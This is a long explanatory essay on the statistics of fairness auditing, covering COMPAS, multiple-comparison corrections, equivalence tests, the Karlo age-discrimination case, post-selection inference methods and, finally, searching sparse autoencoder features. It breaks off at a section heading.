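COMPAS is a tool used in US courts that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

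Both statements can be true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second as high risk, and 70% of those labelled in each group reoffend. The tool therefore wrongly labels 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend in the first group, or 30%, and 120 of the 600 in the second, or 20%. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to receive it in the first group as in the second.

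Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS on ProPublica's data for 6,781 people, counting scores of 5 and above as high risk. They formed 58 groups (48 according to another passage) from combinations of race, sex and age. They flagged a group if its false positive rate, the share of people labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend, was more than 5 points above the average. They held the false discovery rate at 10%. Among African-American defendants, the audit flagged the younger ones, but it also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

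They then audited Northpointe's preferred measure, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. The audit flagged three groups as at least 5 percentage points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. The label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants as a whole than for white defendants, by at least 1.87 percentage points with 90% confidence. This supports Northpointe's claim that the label was no less reliable for Black defendants.

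Tang and colleagues applied their formal test to the same comparison and got a higher lower bound, 2.51 points. This is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points, so anyone who set the tolerance after seeing the bound could have chosen the verdict.

### How a correction can shield a developer

Suppose a model's error rate is 8 points higher for one group than for everyone else, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 3 to 13 points, so the disparity is statistically significant. If the developer counts this as one of 134 comparisons, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.56 and the interval widens to about −1 to 17 points. The developer can then truthfully report that "after correction for multiple comparisons, we found no significant disparity". But the best estimate is still 8 points, and the interval now includes disparities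 of up to 17 points, compared with 13 before the correction.

Something close to this happened when Meding and Hagendorff checked for bias on 134 yes-or-no attributes in the model described earlier, which predicts how much care patients use. The table shows the gap by race on three measures, in percentage points.

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
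| Equal opportunity: how often the model identifies patients who do use a lot of care | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate: how often the model is wrong | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity: how often the model predicts high use | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

After the correction, two of the three gaps are no longer significant. Meding and Hagendorff present this as an example of *intra-metric fairness hacking*, in which someone keeps the fairness measure fixed and adds or removes attributes until the result suits them. They think it shows that adjusting the intervals is important.

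Adjusting for the number of tests is right when a critic has tested 134 attributes and published the worst result. But almost any auditor would plan to test race before seeing the data. Correcting that comparison for 133 other attributes, such as whether the patient is widowed, makes a gap that may be as large as 33 points look like nothing. Read this way, the corrected column shows how adding attributes can hide unfairness. Whether to adjust depends on how the comparison was chosen, which the table can't show.

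*Inter-metric fairness hacking* keeps the attribute fixed and searches over fairness measures. On the same data, two of the twelve measures indicated bias against widowed people and the other ten indicated bias against everyone else. A multiple-comparison correction doesn't solve this, because the measures can disagree even without sampling error, as they do for COMPAS. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the measure beforehand and justifying it, for example by a theory of justice. They are unsure about reporting every measure, which could expose hidden moral assumptions but also produces contradictions, so anyone who does it has to explain why some results don't count.

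Some proposed audits certify fairness when they fail to detect disparities. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test whether all disparities are zero and issue "a certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to reject that hypothesis. Under this rule, the earlier lender that refuses 20% of one group and 30% of another would get a certificate about 63% of the time if the auditor had 100 applicants from each group, and it could improve its chances by supplying less data.

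### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* removes this advantage by reversing the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as some margin, and the developer needs enough data to reject it. The standard version uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, the null hypothesis of one test is that the true disparity is +5 or more, and that of the other is that it is −5 or less. The developer has to reject both hypotheses.

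Suppose the estimated disparity is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5:

- Against +5 or more, the estimate is (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2.0 standard errors below the margin, which gives p = 0.023.
- Against −5 or less, the estimate is (2 + 5)/1.5 ≈ 4.7 standard errors above the margin, which gives p < 0.0001.

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the developer has shown that the disparity is within 5 points. The two tests need no correction because the true disparity cannot be both above +5 and below −5, so at most one test can wrongly reject its null hypothesis. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, under which the developer passes if the 90% confidence interval, here −0.5 to 4.5, lies entirely inside the margin. It recommends publishing the interval along with the margin so that readers can see how much the verdict depends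 on the choice of margin.

The 8-point disparity from the previous example fails because its 90% interval, about 4 to 12, extends beyond the 5-point margin. Adding 133 attributes to the family no longer helps the developer, because it widens the interval and makes it harder to fit inside the margin. Failing does not prove a violation, since the interval includes values below 5, so the auditor should call the group unresolved.

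Equivalence tests also suit large companies better. If a lender has half a million applicants in each of two groups, the difference between refusal rates of 20.0% and 20.2% is statistically significant, although hardly anyone would call it discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) adopts equivalence tests partly for this reason. With more data, the interval narrows, which helps a fair model pass instead of exposing it to complaints about trivial gaps. The paper takes its margins from the tolerances in existing regulatory guidance. The source matters because a developer who could set the margin after seeing the results would choose one just wide enough to pass.

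When many groups are tested, the need for a correction depends on the claim. A developer who claims that *every* group is within the margin can test each one at the 5% level without a correction, because the claim requires every test to pass. If one group is outside the margin, its test will pass at most 5% of the time, so the developer will make the false claim at most that often. A developer who tests 58 groups and announces the ones that passed needs simultaneous bounds, because each test is another chance to wrongly certify a group. The claim about every group is hard to establish even for a fair model. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, all 58 will pass about 0.2% of the time.

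### Groups too small to clear

Equivalence tests need many people. The table shows the smallest margin that an auditor has an 80% chance of establishing when a lender refuses 20% of all applicants and exactly 20% of the group being tested.

| People in the group | One group tested | One of 58 groups, Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 18 points |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 7.9 points |
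| 2,000 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

A 5-point margin requires about 550 people from the group, or 1,250 with the correction. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample would need 55,000 or 125,000 people, so an auditor would do better to sample the group separately. These figures assume the group has no disparity. If the lender's true refusal rate for the group is 22%, still well within the margin, the auditor needs about 1,180 people even without the correction.

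Ordinary tests for a disparity have a similar limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of refusals that would count as significant for each group size and overall refusal rate. Very small groups cannot reach significance. If a lender refuses 80% of all applicants, a group of 13 would all be refused by chance 5.5% of the time, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a 15-point gap was detectable in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120.

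One response is to relax the standard for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a definition by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population and requires the product to be below a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 point, a group that makes up half the population may have a disparity of up to 2 points, and one that makes up 2% may have a disparity of up to 50. Kearns and colleagues needed the weighting because small groups are hard to measure. Cherian and Candès also weight by group size but then divide the weight out, so a small group gets a wide interval rather than a lower standard of fairness. This seems clearly better because it keeps the uncertainty visible.

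*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw disparity, the confidence interval, the number of people and the smallest detectable effect for every group, and treating groups without a clear result as unresolved. An auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups, though merging can hide harm to a small group by averaging it with other groups' results. A regulator can impose rules that do not depend on statistical significance. *KAISEN* similarly marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that too little data is not evidence that no disparity exists.

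### Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works

The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, faced the same dispute over the size of a family of tests in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017). In March 2009 the company dismissed about 100 salaried employees. Individual directors decided whom to dismiss, without training or written guidelines. Several employees over 50 sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. They argued that the dismissals had disproportionately affected people over 50, whether or not anyone intended it.

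The first question was whether the plaintiffs could make that comparison. The company had treated workers in their forties better, so including them in the older group would have made the disparity look smaller. The Third Circuit held that the plaintiffs could rely on a subgroup because the Act prohibits discrimination based on age, not discrimination against everyone over 40 as a group. Other appeals courts had decided otherwise, partly out of concern that employers would have to achieve parity among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups". The Third Circuit answered that a statistical disparity is never enough by itself to establish liability. Plaintiffs must also identify the practice that caused it, and employers can defend themselves by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

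The plaintiffs' expert, Michael Campion, had compared dismissal rates above and below several ages, and would have testified that employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 were more likely to lose their jobs. He did not apply a Bonferroni correction. The company's expert, James Rosenberger, said that Campion had tested five age groups, so the threshold should be 0.01, and that none of the results would then be significant. Campion replied that he had tested only four. He had left out employees over 60 because the company had dismissed only 14 of them, too few to detect an effect, and Rosenberger had tested that group himself. Campion also argued that he had tested a single hypothesis, that the risk of dismissal rises with age, rather than searching at random, and that nearly all of his tests supported it.

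The trial judge excluded Campion's testimony and called his analysis "data-snooping, plain and simple". The Third Circuit vacated that decision because the judge had applied "an incorrectly rigorous standard for reliability". Expert evidence has to rest on good grounds, but it does not have to be correct in every respect. The lack of a correction may only make it less persuasive. The court said that the omission could sometimes be serious enough to justify exclusion, and pointed to a district court decision that had cited an article placing the main danger at 20 to 40 comparisons or more. It sent the question of whether to admit Campion's testimony back to the trial court to decide under the proper standard.

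The choice of correction mattered more than the experts' disagreement over four groups or five. According to the trial court's ruling, Campion's z-scores for the three older groups ranged from 2.15 to 2.46, which correspond to p-values of about 0.03 to 0.014. The score for workers over 40 was 1.51, with a p-value of 0.13. With four tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so no result is significant. Holm's first step uses the same threshold, so it also finds nothing. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the third smallest p-value only has to be below 0.0375, so all three disparities are significant. Bonferroni was also a poor fit because everyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so the tests largely repeat each other. A single test of whether dismissals became more likely with age would have matched Campion's hypothesis and needed no correction. He submitted a supplementary analysis that he said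 used only one test, but the Third Circuit did not assess it.

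## Testing a rule on the data that suggested it

The experts in *Karlo* disagreed about how many tests Campion had run. An auditor who knows the selection rule can adjust for the rule itself, and the count may then not matter. Suppose a lender tests a feature and reports it only if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The feature scores 2.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.012, because a useless feature lands at least that far from zero 1.2% of the time. But the lender reports only 5% of useless features, and the ones that score 2.5 or more are all among them. Given that the auditor has heard about the feature at all, the p-value is

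$$\frac{0.012}{0.05} \approx 0.25 .$$

A quarter of the useless features that the lender reports would look at least this good. Because the lender selects which features to report, a feature needs a score of about 3.02 to be significant at the 5% level.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes controlling the *selective type I error rate*, which is the error rate among the tests that someone actually performs, instead of the usual error rate. Its guiding principle is "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In the paper's example, scientists follow up only effects with a z-score beyond 1 in either direction. If they then use the ordinary cutoff of 1.96, they get a false positive in 16% of the tests they run on effects that are zero. A cutoff of 2.41 lowers this to 5%.

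Allowing for the selection also changes the confidence interval. For a score of 2.5, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 standard errors. The interval that allows for the selection runs from −0.4 to 4.3, so it includes zero. For a score of 5, the two intervals are almost identical, because a feature that strong would have passed the lender's filter anyway.

The adjusted p-value is correct only if the selection rule is described correctly. Phone contracts, the best of the lender's 1,000 variables, had a z-score of about 3.39, which gives an unadjusted p-value of 0.0007. If the lender says that it reports every variable with a score beyond 1.96, the adjusted p-value is 0.0007/0.05, or 0.014. In fact it reported only the top variable, so phone contracts had to beat the runner-up's score. With 1,000 useless, unrelated variables, a typical runner-up scores 3.14, which a single useless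 variable exceeds 0.17% of the time. The adjusted p-value is then 0.0007/0.0017, or about 0.41. A lender can therefore make a weak result look significant by misdescribing its rule.

When the description is right, researchers don't have to agree on a family of comparisons. Fithian and colleagues prove that if every research group in a field controls its own selective error rate at 5%, then in the long run at most 5% of the true null hypotheses that the groups choose to test will give false positives. This doesn't limit the number of false positives. If a lender tests 1,000 useless variables and reports every one with a test statistic beyond 1.96, it will report about 50, and two or three of those will also pass the adjusted test.

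### Splitting the data

The simplest way to get a valid test is *data splitting*, which means searching one part of the data and testing the result on the other. If the two parts are independent, the analyst can treat the result as if it had been chosen before the second part was collected, so an ordinary test works. This holds for any search method, whether the search was over features, groups or trained models.

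Splitting the data leaves less for both finding a rule and testing it. Suppose one of the lender's 1,000 variables has a true correlation of 0.15 with default and the other 999 are unrelated to it. The table shows how often an analyst would find the correlated variable and confirm it at the 5% level.

| Method | Real variable ranks first | Ranks first and passes |
|---|---|---|
| Search 250 borrowers, test the winner on the other 250 | 16% | 10% |
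| Search all 500, test the winner against the runner-up's score | 48% | 22% |
| Search all 500, Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests | 48% | 24% |
| Search all 500, test the winner on 500 new borrowers | 48% | 44% |

Splitting the data does worst here, mostly because of the search. With 250 borrowers, a variable with a real correlation of 0.15 usually shows a weaker correlation than the strongest of 999 noise variables, so the analyst tests the wrong one. Testing the best five variables, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the success rate only from 10% to about 14%. Collecting new data works much better than any of the alternatives, but it also doubles the number of borrowers.

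An auditor should ask when and how the developer made the split. A developer who dislikes the result of one random split can draw another, so the split should be dated before the search began.

### Conditional inference after the lasso

The p-value of 0.25 is an example of *conditional inference*, which uses all the data for the search and then compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same question. This was easy with one feature and one cutoff. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do it for the lasso, a common automatic search method.

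The *lasso* is a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j| ,$$

where y_i is the outcome for case i, x_i is the list of its features and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the ones the lasso has selected. Their conditional test has five steps:

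1. Run the lasso, and record which features it keeps and whether each coefficient is positive or negative.
2. Write down the conditions under which it would keep the same features with the same signs. Lee and colleagues proved that these are linear inequalities in the outcomes, Ay ≤ b. Some of them fix the signs, and the rest say that no excluded feature explains enough of what is left over to get in.
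3. Fit an ordinary regression on the features that the lasso kept. The coefficient of interest is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the analyst can separate the data into this one number and a remainder that is independent of it.
4. Hold the remainder fixed. The inequalities then reduce to a lower limit V⁻ and an upper limit V⁺ for the coefficient. Outside these limits, the lasso would have made a different selection.
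5. Compare the coefficient with a normal distribution that is cut off at the two limits, called a *truncated normal distribution*.

For an estimate x with standard error σ and a possible true value μ, the last step calculates

$$F(x) = \frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{V^- - \mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{V^+ - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{V^- - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} ,$$

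where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ is the true value, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The 95% interval therefore consists of every μ for which F is between 0.025 and 0.975. With x = 2.5, μ = 0, σ = 1, a lower limit of 1.96 and no upper limit, 1 − F is 0.25, as in the example at the start.

Conditioning on the signs makes the calculation easy but discards information. In the opening example, an analyst who also conditions on the positive sign gets an interval from −4.5 to 4.3 instead of −0.4 to 4.3. To avoid this, the analyst would have to work out the limits for every possible combination of signs, and 20 selected features have more than a million. Lee and colleagues found that conditioning on the signs barely widens the intervals when the effects are strong but makes them very wide when the effects are weak. The features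 that only just passed selection get the widest intervals, which seems right because the search is most likely to have picked those by luck.

In a test of the method on a dataset of diabetes patients, the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were about as wide as ordinary ones that ignore the search, while intervals from data splitting were 1.41 times as wide. One blood measurement, S3, was significant in the ordinary analysis but not in the conditional analysis or with data splitting.

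An auditor should check the method's assumptions before accepting such an interval. The method needs normally distributed noise of constant size and a good estimate of that size. It also treats the penalty λ as fixed, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the analyst tuned λ on the same outcomes. A lender's outcome, default, is yes or no, so the normal distribution is only an approximation. Fithian and colleagues warn that an approximation that works for an ordinary test may fail after conditioning, because the truncated distribution depends on the far tail. Testing the best of 1,000 variables against a runner-up at 3.14 relies on that tail.

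The interval also describes only the effect of phone contracts after adjusting for the other features that the lasso kept. If the lasso had also kept income, the coefficient would have measured a different effect, one adjusted for income as well.

### Covering every model the analyst could have chosen

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, avoid describing the search altogether. They list every model that the analyst could have ended up with and make the intervals wide enough to cover all the coefficients in all of the models at once. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors, where K is the smallest number that satisfies

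$$P\left(\max_{M}\ \max_{j \in M} |t_{j \cdot M}| \le K\right) \ge 0.95 .$$

Here M runs over the possible models and t is the error in the estimate for feature j in model M, divided by the estimate's standard error. If the largest of these errors is below K, so is the error for whichever coefficient the analyst reports. The guarantee therefore holds for any method of choosing among the listed models. Berk and colleagues say that analysts may improvise, change their minds or reject a variable after looking at a plot. The guarantee even holds for someone who searches all the models for the most significant coefficient, and K is the smallest value that covers that case.

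Twenty features have about a million possible combinations, with more than ten million coefficients in total. Berk and colleagues found that simulations could calculate K accurately for up to about 20 features. As the number of features p grows, K can grow as slowly as √(log p) or as fast as √p, depending on how the features are correlated. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper bound of roughly 0.866√p, which is 8.7 standard errors for 100 features, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The increase was much smaller in the diabetes data, where the intervals were 1.36 times as wide as ordinary ones.

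An analyst can reduce K by ruling out models before looking at the outcomes. A lender that commits to using at most three of 20 features has 1,350 models to cover instead of a million. If it instead commits to testing 1,000 unrelated features one at a time, K is about 4.05, almost the same as with a Bonferroni correction. Phone contracts would then fail because their value of 3.39 is below K.

Berk and colleagues' method doesn't require any of the models to be correct, but it assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) describes the method as available only for continuous outcomes, which would exclude a yes-or-no outcome such as default. Other statisticians have since extended the approach to other kinds of noise.

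### Carving, thinning and added noise

Data splitting wastes information because the final test ignores the first half of the data. A variable that passes the first stage with a score of 4 counts no more than one that barely passes with 2.1. *Data carving*, which Fithian and colleagues introduced, searches one part of the data but tests on the full dataset, conditioning only on the fact that the search led to this question.

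Suppose the lender searches one half of its borrowers, keeps any variable that scores beyond 1.96, and then finds a score of 1.5 in the other half. Splitting gives a p-value of 0.13 whatever the first score was. With carving, the p-value is about 0.002 if the first score was 4, and 0.12 if it was 2.1. Fithian and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions some other valid test is always at least as powerful as data splitting, and sometimes more powerful. But carving, unlike splitting, requires a description of the search precise enough to calculate with. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) applies carving to the lasso and extends it to logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

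*Data thinning* splits the information in each case instead of splitting the cases, which helps when every case is unique. Suppose a lender has one complaint count for each of 50 branches and wants to find the worst branch. It cannot search half of the branches and test on the rest, because the worst branch is in only one half. It can instead toss a coin for each complaint, use the complaints that came up heads to pick a branch, and use the tails to test that choice. If the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate, the two new counts for each branch are independent. If complaints arrive in clusters, for example because a customer posts a template for others to copy, the two counts are not independent and the test will give too many false positives.

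A similar method works for normally distributed estimates. The analyst draws random noise with the same variance as the estimate, then adds it to the estimate to make one copy and subtracts it to make another. The copies are independent, but each has twice the variance of the original, the same increase as from halving the sample. The analyst has to know the estimate's variance, because the copies are correlated if the noise has a different variance.

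Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add noise to the choice but not to the test. They reason that a search does little harm if its result hardly depends on the particular dataset. They call a selection *η-stable* if someone who knows the method and the population, but hasn't seen the data, could make a random guess with nearly the same probabilities as the method has on the actual data. With high probability over the data, the guess's probability for each possible selection must be within a factor of e^η of the method's. An analyst who wants 95% intervals after such a selection can use ordinary intervals with an error rate of 0.05 × e^−η. If η is 0, the data have no influence on the choice and the ordinary interval needs no correction.

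To make the choice stable, the analyst adds random noise to every score before picking the largest. Less noise gives a better choice but a wider interval. For the lender's 1,000 variables, one of Zrnic and Jordan's settings (η = 1) gives an interval of ±2.6 standard errors, much narrower than the ±4.06 of a Bonferroni correction. However, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 12, and the best score was 3.39, so the lender would in effect be picking a variable at random. The method is more useful when the best score is far above the rest or there are fewer candidates. In simulations with 50 cases and 50 to 200 features, the method led to features closer to the best one than data splitting did, for intervals of similar width. It also works for data that an analyst can't split into independent parts, such as measurements from neighbouring places or successive days. The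 analyst must add the noise before choosing, so the method doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished search.

### Groups that the data suggested

In a fairness audit, the auditor is often searching for a group. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data in half when the group is found in the data. Two recent methods use the data more fully than this split does.

Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, look for a group whose average outcome is above a cutoff fixed in advance. An auditor could use their method to find applicants whom a lender refuses more than 30% of the time:

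1. Start with all applicants as the candidate group, and hide their outcomes.
2. Reveal a random portion of the outcomes, or rely on earlier knowledge, to predict who has a low chance of refusal.
3. Shrink the candidate group by removing the kinds of applicants with the lowest predicted chance, until at least one more applicant falls outside.
4. Reveal the outcomes of the applicants who have just left, and update the prediction.
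5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. At any point, test whether the refusal rate in the remaining group is above 30%, using up part of the 5% error rate each time, and stop at the first success.

The method works because every decision about the group's boundary uses only people outside it. Nobody has looked at the outcomes of the people still inside, so they are like a fresh random sample from the group. The tests overlap heavily, and Cheng and colleagues use this by calculating each threshold given that all the earlier tests failed. The analyst can use any machine-learning model, or a hunch, to decide where to cut.

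Chiseling is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of reporting a group whose true average is at or below the cutoff. For yes-or-no outcomes, this guarantee holds at any sample size, provided that the cases are independent draws from one population. For other outcomes, it holds in large samples, with limits on how small the groups and the shares of the error rate can be. Cheng and colleagues compared methods by multiplying the size of the reported group by how far its average exceeded the cutoff. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, chiseling at its best scored 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method, which had the same kind of guarantee.

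They also applied chiseling to 36,501 responses to a US survey that asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". The second wording raises support by about 35 percentage points on average. With a cutoff of 45 points, chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the observed difference was 50 points. The guarantee covers the claim that the true difference is above 45 points, not the figure of 50. It no longer holds if the analyst looks at the hidden outcomes. To prevent this in an audit, a third party could hold the records and release them as the group shrinks.

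León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, estimate how large the effect is in a group that a search picked for its large effect. They work on clinical trials, where researchers may search for patients whom a treatment harms. The search goes through a fixed list of groups, such as "older than 60 with a tumour under 35 mm", and reports the one with the worst result. With two measurements and four cut points for each, the list has up to 136 groups. Their correction re-runs the competition between the groups:

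1. Estimate the effect in every group on the list, and calculate how much each patient influences each estimate.
2. Give every patient a random weight, and use the same weights to shift all the estimates together. This imitates drawing a new sample of patients.
3. Apply the selection rule to the shifted estimates, and record how far the new winner's estimate moved.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Winners tend to be groups whose estimates moved up, and the average movement measures how much the search exaggerates.
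5. Subtract that average from the original estimate, along with a smaller correction for the group first chosen, and calculate an interval from the same draws.

Because groups share patients, using one set of weights for the whole list preserves the overlap between them. This is also faster than repeating the entire search. On a breast cancer trial, 5,000 draws took less than half a second, while 1,000 repeats of the search took between one and ten minutes.

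León and Anderson tested the correction in simulated trials with a group for which the treatment made no difference. They measured the *hazard ratio*, the rate of bad events with the treatment divided by the rate without it, which was 1 for that group. The uncorrected estimate for the group the search reported was 63% too high on average, and the corrected one was about 7% too low. When the treatment protected the group, with a true hazard ratio of 0.75, the uncorrected estimate averaged 1.59 in trials of 500 patients, so an analyst would have reported serious harm.

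The theory holds only if the list of groups doesn't depend on the outcomes and the search ranks groups by the same number that the researchers report. Even then, the correction can leave an error about as large as the standard error when several groups are nearly tied for the top rank. On the breast cancer trial, the quick method gave a hazard ratio of 1.44 for one group and the full repetition gave 1.94, although in theory the two should agree in large samples. I would not base a regulatory decision on either figure.

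The correction also does not stop false alarms. In the simulations where no group was harmed, the three search methods that León and Anderson tried still declared a harmed group in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. They say that their method does not control this rate and recommend estimating it separately by simulation. Chiseling, by contrast, controls false alarms but in its basic form does not estimate the size of the effect. An auditor needs control of false alarms to accuse a lender, and an estimate of the effect's size to calculate compensation.

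### When nobody can write down the selection rule

Suppose the lender's analyst plots default against dozens of variables. She notices that borrowers over 60 look odd and leaves them out. Phone contracts are more clearly related to payments 90 days late than to default, so she changes the outcome. She counts only contracts from the past two years because the older records seem unreliable. Each choice is sensible and she runs only one test, but she made the choices after looking at the data, a problem Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths.

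Conditional inference requires the analyst to describe the set of datasets that would have led her to the same test. She can't, because she doesn't know what she would have done if the plot had looked slightly different. Carving fails for the same reason. The intervals of Berk and colleagues allow for informal choices, but only among models on a list drawn up in advance. Their list varies only the features, so it doesn't cover dropping older borrowers or changing the outcome. A longer list could cover those options if someone had thought of them before she opened the data.

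*Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) extends data carving to selection rules that are hard to describe mathematically, by approximating the distribution of the data given the selection. This is a real advance for complicated algorithms, but it still requires some way to tell which other datasets would have led to the same selection. An analyst who made the selection by looking at plots can't supply this, because they can't look at 1,000 simulated sets of plots without being influenced by what they have already seen.

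If a language model did the original search, an auditor could give the same model the same instructions and many simulated datasets in which nothing predicts default, then count how often it reports a result as strong as the real one. In Miao and colleagues' experiment each run cost $1.68, so 1,000 runs would cost about $1,700. The answer would be informative only if the auditor had the exact model version and prompts, and if no person had steered the original run. Even a single remark such as "try the younger borrowers" would be a problem, because the auditor can't know what that person would have suggested on the simulated data. The simulated data would also have to resemble the real data closely enough for the model to make the same kinds of choices.

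Testing the rule on fresh data works in all of these cases. The analyst writes down the final rule, including the outcome, the exclusions and the definition of a recent contract, and someone else tests it once on borrowers who weren't in the search. How she found the rule then no longer matters, as long as nobody has already used those borrowers to choose between earlier versions.

She can't create fresh data by splitting the old data afterwards. Suppose phone contracts are useless and their score of 3.39 on all 500 borrowers was luck. If she sets aside a random 250 and calls them held-out, phone contracts will be significant in that half about 73% of the time instead of 5%, because those borrowers helped produce the lucky score.

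The new sample should also be large enough to detect an effect smaller than the reported one, because searching over many features tends to produce overestimates. For a 90% chance of confirming the correlation, another 500 borrowers are enough if its true value is 0.15, but about 1,640 are needed if it is 0.08.

### What held-out data cannot fix

Held-out data protect against luck in the search, but they won't reveal an error that affects both parts of the data in the same way. One such error is *leakage*, where the data include information that the rule wouldn't have in real use. For example, the lender's debt collectors might update a borrower's phone record whenever they trace a new number. Borrowers who default would then have more recorded contracts because they defaulted. The correlation would be just as strong in the held-out half, but worthless for deciding on a new application. To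 catch this, an auditor has to find out when the lender recorded each field.

Information can also leak between the two parts. If many borrowers have two loans, a random split of loans will put some borrowers in both parts, and the test will partly repeat the search. The lender should split by borrower, or by household if partners share their finances. Cases that are close in time or place cause a similar problem, and Fithian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to split such data into independent parts.

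Measurement errors shared by the original and held-out data are harder to detect. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups default, but the lender records 90% of the defaults in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are 9% and 6%. A search may find that gap, and a held-out sample will confirm it, with a smaller p-value if the sample is larger. The same happens when an audit of a tool like COMPAS measures reoffending by arrests and the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Exposing the error requires a different measurement, such as having people who don't know the original labels review a sample of case files.

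Finally, the held-out borrowers come from the same past records as the borrowers in the search. If the lender moves into a new region, or phone companies start offering rewards for switching, a real relation may disappear. Applicants may also learn that switching counts against them and stop. Testing on the most recent borrowers, or on a branch that the search left out, is therefore a tougher check than testing on a random half. The lender also knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to, so neither half of its data includes anyone it refused. To learn about the applicants it refuses, it would have to approve some of them.

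## Checking explanations built from a model's internal features

New data can show that phone contracts predict default, but not that the lender's model relies on them. To show that it does, a developer may cite evidence from inside the model. A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them from layer to layer. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applications, and the model's developer reports that an internal feature for "unstable contact details" is active whenever the model rejects an applicant. The developer probably found that feature by searching tens of thousands of candidates, and named it afterwards.

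### Where the candidates come from

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. It does this by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few directions at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

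$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

Each d_j is a direction, z_j is how strongly it is active on this input, and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

where the second term is a penalty like the lasso's and pushes most entries to zero. A direction and its activity together make up a *sparse autoencoder feature*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features and never mentions refusals or contact details, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

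In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for one small language model and 131,072 for another. To find a feature that "explains" a behaviour, an analyst labels some texts, records every feature's activity on them, and ranks the features by how well they track the label. The analyst then reads the texts that activate the top feature most strongly and names the feature.

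Suppose there are 32,768 features, all unrelated to the label and to each other, and 4,096 texts. About 1,640 features will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The formula used for the lender's 1,000 variables gives the best feature a typical correlation with the label of about 0.07, or about 0.25 with only 300 texts. The analyst searches a second time when naming the feature, because they can try any phrase that fits the texts that activate it most strongly.

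### The dead salmon

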